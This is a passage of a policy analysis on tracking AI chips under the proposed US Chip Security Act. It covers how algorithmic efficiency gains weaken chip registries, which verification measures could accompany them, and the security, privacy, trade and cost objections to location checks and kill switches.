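This sixfold figure is much less certain than it looks. The value of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, which separately imply yearly gains of about 5-fold, 4-fold and 20-fold. The full range runs from no gain to 50-fold. Rahman uses an earlier estimate of threefold for current progress, and assumes 1.5-fold if a treaty restricts research on algorithms. The table shows what each rate would mean for a result that takes 100,000 chips today, if the type of chip and the length of the training run stay the same.

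| Yearly gain in efficiency | Today | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixfold | 100,000 | 16,700 | 2,800 |
| Threefold | 100,000 | 33,300 | 11,100 |
| 1.5-fold | 100,000 | 66,700 | 44,400 |

A registry that could rule out a hidden cluster of 20,000 chips would be good enough today. It would stay good enough for less than a year at the sixfold rate and almost four years at the 1.5-fold rate.

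Recent evidence suggests that progress has not slowed. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines OpenAI data on how well the company's models predict text after their initial training. Prediction error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Greater computing power could explain part of that change, so it doesn't measure efficiency, but estimates of efficiency gains based on data from before 2026 could easily be too low.

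Anthropic has given more direct evidence. In December, its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in capabilities, and that the company had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at full speed. At 30% of that speed, 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 39,000 H100s running for 100 days, which is about 6% of the 660,000 H100-equivalents that smugglers may have brought into China.

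backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute. That is a reasonable reaction, though "most" models leaves room for the largest ones to have used more, as another user replied. Final training runs also leave out the experiments that came before them. And someone with 39,000 smuggled chips would not have Anthropic's methods, unless they leaked or a rival found them independently.

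### Running a model that already exists

Anyone with a copy of a dangerous model can also use it without training one, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s. At the usual precision of two bytes per parameter, the model takes up 810 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of 11 H100s.

Serving millions of users or running thousands of copies at once as agents would take many more chips than that, but a criminal group may need only a few copies. If a developer publishes a dangerous model, or a thief steals it, no plausible chip registry could stop others from using it. Tracking can help only before then, by making it harder to train the model in secret.

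### Whether efficiency favors small projects

Supporters of compute controls answer that better methods help everyone, including those with the most chips. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects. The access effect makes a given level of performance cheaper to reach. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect means that a given budget buys better performance, so the largest developers also improve while smaller ones catch up to the largest developers' earlier level. Dangerous capabilities would then usually appear first in the largest developers' models, giving governments some time to prepare defenses before they spread.

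This is a good argument for export controls but a weak one for the treaty. Export controls aim to preserve a lead, and a country with ten times the chips can stay ahead even if both countries become six times more efficient. But if the danger begins at a fixed level of capability, the access effect alone will eventually let a small hidden cluster reach that level, however far ahead the leaders are. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leaders use their more advanced models for defense, but the treaty would prevent this by holding the leaders back too.

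Many efficiency gains appear only at large scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared transformers, the design behind today's language models, with LSTMs, an older design. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Earlier research had estimated that efficiency rose 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023, but Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than 100-fold at small scales. A small developer who copies the leaders' methods may therefore gain much less from them.

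Having only a small cluster can also make it harder to discover better methods. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a technique that improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 at 10²⁵ FLOP. A researcher with a small cluster might see almost no benefit from such a technique and drop it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that even a large improvement in algorithms may bring limited gains until developers have enough compute to exploit it.

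So the sixfold rate probably can't continue all the way down to a handful of chips. But the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues used models of at most 29 million parameters, so they are weak evidence about the range that matters most here. A hidden cluster of 17,000 chips is large by the standard of those experiments, and the number of chips needed could at first fall from 100,000 as fast as Ho and colleagues estimate. A hidden project also doesn't have to discover its own methods if other developers publish theirs. AI systems now do part of this research. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish expects this to speed up progress even if training runs don't grow much.

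Governments can also lower their thresholds. McCandlish said that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP alone could miss capable models, and Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ since June. Lowering the threshold works for a law about large developers, who are few and easy to identify, but less well for a registry that already starts at 16 chips. To keep up with sixfold gains, the registry's limit would have to fall below one chip within two years, and well before then it would cover universities and small businesses that pose no danger.

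### What a registry needs beside it

Because a registry can't establish on its own that no hidden project exists, most serious proposals add ways of finding one that don't depend on chip records. Baker and colleagues, whose *Verifying international agreements on AI* (2025) Rahman summarizes, propose six independent layers of verification. They include accounting for chips through a registry, whistleblower programs and intelligence gathering. Rahman rates several measures by how well they would work against distributed training:

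| Measure | Against companies and other private groups | Against states | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry with location verification | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programs | High | Low | Very low |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |

These ratings are one researcher's judgment, but the reasons for them are sensible. Whistleblowers can report a project whose chips never entered any record. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already pays people who report financial misconduct 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties, and the Senate has passed a bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, to create a similar program for chip exports. Inspectors can follow up such a report, and evidence from one site may expose the others. An arms control treaty set a precedent by letting the United States and Russia inspect each other's nuclear sites up to 18 times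 a year. Intelligence agencies can look for unexplained purchases, since even a project split into small pieces has to buy all its hardware.

The value of combining these measures depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose each of three measures has a 50% chance of exposing a hidden project. If their failures are unrelated, all three will miss it only one time in eight. A private company would probably face roughly those odds. A government could considerably improve its chances of staying hidden by simultaneously threatening potential whistleblowers, delaying inspectors and paying for chips through secret budgets. None of the measures in Rahman's table rates better than "medium" against a state.

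Distributed training makes most of these measures work better, because more sites mean more staff, more purchases and more places where something can go wrong. Gains in efficiency make them work less well, because a project that needs 2,800 chips instead of 100,000 leaves fewer gaps in a registry, employs fewer people who might talk and spends less money that an intelligence agency might trace.

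## Security, privacy and trade objections

The fourth premise is that the benefits of tracking outweigh its harms. A registry could catch most smugglers and still do more harm than good if it made chips easier to attack or drove foreign buyers to Huawei.

### Location checks, backdoors and kill switches

Critics and supporters of the Chip Security Act often misunderstand each other because they confuse four features. The table compares these features in the original bill and in the version offered for the defense bill.

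| Feature | Original text, May 2025 | Amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Location check: confirms roughly where a chip is | Commerce must require it in every exported chip | One of several options open to Commerce |
| Performance data: temperature, power use and similar readings from a running chip | No requirement | No requirement |
| Backdoor: hidden access that bypasses a system's protections | No requirement; Commerce must study whether new features would create vulnerabilities | No mandate for anything that would "meaningfully undermine" a chip's cybersecurity |
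| Kill switch: lets somebody disable a chip remotely | Commerce must study such methods and require any it finds appropriate | No mandate, but no ban |

The rules on kill switches changed the most. The May 2025 text, published by the Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga, gave Commerce a year to study "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips, which could mean slowing them down or switching them off. It also had to study "workload verification", meaning checks on what a chip is computing. Commerce would then have had two years to require any method it judged appropriate, without another vote in Congress, so critics who warned about kill switches in 2025 were describing a real possibility.

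The March 2026 committee text, as quoted by Rehman, no longer required a location signal. Shortly before the committee voted, however, Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade group, objected that the latest version raised the possibility of requiring workload checks (DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*). Huizenga's June amendment drops both workload checks and changes to a chip's functionality from the list of methods that Commerce must study.

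Supporters overstate how much protection the bill offers. *The Chip Security Act*, by the advocacy group Center for AI Safety Action Fund, says the Act "explicitly forbids" backdoors and kill switches. But the clause it quotes, which also appears in the June amendment, only bars reading the Act as an instruction to require a kill switch. Commerce could still study "any other method" of preventing unauthorized use, and it would keep its powers under other export laws. Congress could settle this by stating that Commerce may not require a kill switch.

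### The same code on every chip

Nvidia made the best-known argument against built-in controls in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published in August 2025. It argues that such a control creates a single point of failure, because an attacker who learns to use it on one chip can use it on all of them. The consequences could be severe, since Nvidia's chips run hospital scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems. Nvidia compares building in a kill switch to selling a car and keeping a remote control for its parking brake.

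This is a strong argument against kill switches, but the essay doesn't discuss location checks. Many of its examples would also fall outside the June amendment, which gives Commerce no mandate over chips that aren't designed or marketed for AI data centers.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which opposes the Act, applies the argument to location checks. Governments and armed forces in the United States and allied countries buy the same chips that smugglers do. A hostile intelligence service that found a flaw in the checking system might use it to locate or disrupt sensitive chips. Old chips could keep the flaw for years after the rules changed. The June amendment exempts chips inside the United States, but that protects them only if makers leave the extra code off domestic chips. If one version of the firmware is cheaper to maintain than two, American data centers may get the code as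 well.

Mark Dalton of the R Street Institute objects to CSET's preferred design, which would use a chip's secure area to sign replies. That area exists to protect customers' data, even from the cloud company that runs the server. Dalton argues that adding a network path to it would defeat its purpose, and that the trusted servers would become a second target because they connect to every tracked chip.

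The Action Fund replies that most of this technology already exists. Modern AI chips can prove their configuration to a distant computer, a feature called remote attestation, and large cloud providers rely on it. The chips also already have the necessary communication hardware, according to AI Frontiers, so Nvidia would only need to issue a firmware update. The added risk is therefore probably smaller than Dalton suggests. But adding code to the most sensitive part of a chip still creates more places for mistakes, and customers can currently choose whether to use attestation.

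The Action Fund also glosses over that choice when it quotes Nvidia as accepting that "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors". In Nvidia's essay, the word "optional" comes just before that phrase, and a feature that the law requires isn't optional. User control also weakens the case for the feature, since the user may be the smuggler.

The damage an attacker could do depends mostly on what the code can do. If a system only times and signs replies, an attacker who took it over could learn a chip's rough location or forge an answer. An attacker who knocked the trusted servers offline could make thousands of chips stop reporting and flood BIS with false alarms. These would be serious failures, but less serious than the takeover of a kill switch, which could let an attacker shut down a country's AI data centers. This comparison assumes that engineers keep the location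 code separate from the customer's data, and a bug could break that separation. The June amendment tells Commerce to consult cybersecurity experts, but an independent attempt to break the system before it goes onto millions of chips would be better evidence of its security than consultation.

### The Clipper chip

Nvidia and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy compare built-in controls to the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed to encrypt phone calls and data. Under the plan, introduced in 1993, the government would hold copies of the keys so that investigators could decrypt users' communications. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a serious flaw in the design. According to the Center, only one commercial phone ever included the chip, and it lost its political support.

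Clipper was much more intrusive than a location check, since it gave the government access to the content of private conversations, while a ping reveals only an approximate distance. A ping system also doesn't need a central store of secret keys like the government's copies of Clipper keys, which a thief could have used to decrypt users' messages. The private key that signs a ping stays on the chip, and the trusted server needs only the matching public key, which can't be used to forge a signature. An attacker could still try to compromise the chips or the servers.

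The flaw itself is a closer parallel. Blaze showed that users could keep the encryption while shutting the government out, although the Center wrongly describes the flaw as letting unauthorized people in through the backdoor. A smuggler who forged a location reply would likewise keep using the chip while defeating the government's check. A government could therefore require tracking and persuade honest customers to accept it, then find that smugglers have got around it.

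The Action Fund offers two further differences: a ping needs no new hardware, and companies rather than the government would run the process. The first doesn't matter much, because the software would still be compulsory. The second depends on how much information Commerce decides to collect itself.

### What a registry reveals about owners

A list of who owns how many chips is valuable even if nobody sees what the chips are computing. A competitor could use it to work out who is preparing a large training run. A foreign military could use it to choose which buildings to attack. For a cloud company, a record of each chip's end user is close to a customer list.

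The Action Fund responds that chip makers already collect more information than a location ping would provide. Operators monitor each chip's power use and temperature, and the Action Fund notes that power patterns could reveal when a company is training a model. A ping would place a chip only within about 50 miles. Even that is optimistic for many sites, because a server would have to receive the reply within about half a millisecond to confirm that distance. The Action Fund adds that companies would hold the location data and notify the government only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

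That argument works for pings but is weak for a registry, which the Act would let Commerce keep itself. The 2025 text let Commerce demand the information it needed for the registry from companies with export licenses. The June amendment extends this to anyone involved in designing, making, selling, distributing or physically securing the chips. If Commerce used these powers, it would get the data before any problem arose, and the record could contain a street address even if the pings gave only a rough location.

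The June amendment applies the confidentiality provisions of existing export law, which restrict public disclosure, to the registry. It also directs Commerce to clarify how companies should share information securely. But it sets no specific limit on which other agencies may use the registry, or on how long Commerce may keep an entry after the owner scraps the chip. Congress could add such limits without making the registry less useful against smugglers.

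In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), policy researcher Dean Ball thinks that governments should aim for "a modicum of order" rather than absolute control over all AI development, which he considers unachievable and others consider undesirable. He would concentrate on the few companies building the most advanced models, because the state can already see them fairly easily. A registry of every chip would instead cover mostly owners who pose no unusual danger.

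This concern remains even though Nvidia already has more data, because customers can decline Nvidia's software or buy from someone else but can't opt out of a government registry. Ball's approach has its own gap, though, because regulators can't use rules for known companies to find an undeclared cluster.

The fear that the system's uses will widen also has some basis. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the Act, plans to introduce a stricter bill next year that would require a license to operate an advanced chip. A chip without a valid license couldn't connect (Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), relaying an MIT Technology Review interview). For an owner who loses the license, that would be very close to a kill switch. Congress would have to pass Foster's plan separately from the current Act, but a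 working system for identifying and contacting every chip would make such a law easier to carry out.

A treaty registry would reveal far more than export enforcement needs, because omitting military clusters would defeat the registry's purpose. Rivals would learn the size of each other's most sensitive computing projects.

### Whether foreign buyers would leave

Industry groups argue that tracking would drive customers away from American companies. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, opposed "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" mechanisms and warned that they could undermine global trust in American chips (*SIA Statement on Chip Security Act*, 2026). In July 2025, the association and other trade groups wrote to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, calling the tracking requirements "burdensome" and asking for a full review of feasibility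 and technical standards first (Transformer, *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*).

The Action Fund calls this a catch-22, because the associations oppose deploying the technology and then cite the lack of deployment as a reason to doubt it. That criticism is fair up to a point, but Commerce could take a middle course by testing checks on a few thousand chips in data centers whose operators agree, before requiring them everywhere.

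ITI's Flynn says American chipmakers might lose customers because Chinese companies would advertise their chips as "tracking-free", and buyers would have to choose between better American hardware and a Chinese product that seemed more private. He says some countries are looking to replace American software with open-source alternatives, and others have banned certain American software from government use. These examples show that trust in US technology is fragile, but they concern software and predate any tracking mandate, so they don't show that location checks would reduce sales. Flynn himself calls allied governments' worries about US technology "unfounded".

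The best-documented reaction comes from China. In 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip it had designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits. According to Fortune (2025), the regulators cited unnamed American experts' claims that Nvidia had mature technology to track and remotely disable its chips, and mentioned US lawmakers' call for tracking. A proposal that hadn't become law thus gave a foreign government a reason, or a pretext, to question an American product. The Chinese government also wants its companies to use domestic chips, so its reaction is weak evidence of what a buyer in Germany or Brazil would do.

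Foreign buyers already have reason to suspect that the US government tracks some hardware. Reuters, as quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025), reported that US authorities have secretly put location trackers in selected chip shipments. An openly announced check with published code might harm trust less than a hidden device that a customer discovers.

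Supporters predict that tracking would increase exports. The Action Fund argues that without it, Washington must either block sales to countries where smuggling is common or accept that some chips will reach China. With verification, Washington could allow more sales to trusted buyers, who have limited alternatives because China can't yet supply world demand. This is plausible, and the added exports would directly offset the cost that industry fears. However, the June amendment would only have Commerce recommend possible relaxations of export controls to Congress, so a buyer in Malaysia would face verification immediately but might never get easier access.

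### The load on resellers and small owners

The burden of custody tracking would fall heavily on companies that make little profit from each chip. In 2025, CNAS recommended that distributors investigate their customers more thoroughly and require the firms they supply to do the same. It also suggested that BIS require a notice for every export, re-export and change of ownership. This would give investigators much better records, but a server that changes hands four times would require four notices.

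Unless the rules gave small owners a cheaper way to comply, they would pay more per chip than large owners because much of the cost is fixed. In a hypothetical case, keeping records and hosting an annual audit might cost a firm with 16 chips $50,000 a year and a cloud company with 100,000 chips $1 million. The small firm would then pay $3,125 per chip each year, and the cloud company would pay $10.

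The paperwork options also favor American companies. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 2025) allowed only companies with US headquarters and their subsidiaries to certify that their chips were accounted for. The June amendment adds other entities that Commerce considers reliable. A Malaysian data center could therefore qualify, but it would need Commerce's approval, so American competitors would still have an advantage.

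Some of allied governments' most sensitive data centers have no internet connection, so their chips can't answer pings. The Action Fund points out that audits and company attestations would work instead, but a defense ministry may object even more to auditors in its data center than to pings. The June amendment requires Commerce to explain how its rules would apply in countries with strict privacy laws or laws that require data to stay in the country, and to be flexible where necessary.

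### What a check would cost and what Nvidia can do

The Semiconductor Industry Association calls the proposed features "complex, costly, and unproven", and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy expects them to need extra components and power. Those concerns apply mainly to new hardware, and the June amendment doesn't give Commerce a mandate to require any. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Location Verification for AI Chips* found that a software-only check seemed feasible and relatively cheap. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, a former Intel firmware engineer, told AI Frontiers that he didn't think it would be much work for Nvidia. The trusted servers could be rented from cloud companies.

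The effect on a chip's performance should also be tiny. A chip that spent 10 milliseconds answering one signal an hour would lose less than 0.001% of its working time. Security testing, support for old chips and investigating false alarms would probably cost much more than the signals.

In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets data center operators monitor their chips and can indicate which country the chips are in. Customers choose whether to install the software, which uses the chips' existing security features, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*. Google also tracks the location of its own AI chips, two people with direct knowledge of its operations told Reuters.

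Foster says that Nvidia has gone further in private. He told MIT Technology Review that when he discussed the Act's technical safeguards with the company's representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond when the magazine asked it to confirm the account. Foster wants the bill to pass, but his account fits a May 2025 report in AI Frontiers that Nvidia had said a system to transmit limited data, including location, would be technically feasible to develop.

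The industry's claim that location checks may be infeasible looks weak if it means that Nvidia can't make a chip report which country it is in. Making that report reliable when the chip's owner wants to deceive is much harder, and neither Fleet Intelligence nor Google's system shows whether Nvidia could do it. Fleet Intelligence is optional software that a smuggler can decline to install, and Google controls both its chips and the buildings that house them.

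Nvidia also argues publicly that smuggling is too small a problem to justify the effort. In October 2026, when MIT Technology Review asked whether Fleet Intelligence could help prevent smuggling, the company called diversion "a drop in the bucket" compared with China's domestic computing power. That claim is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's central estimate that smuggled chips supply about a third of China's AI computing capacity.
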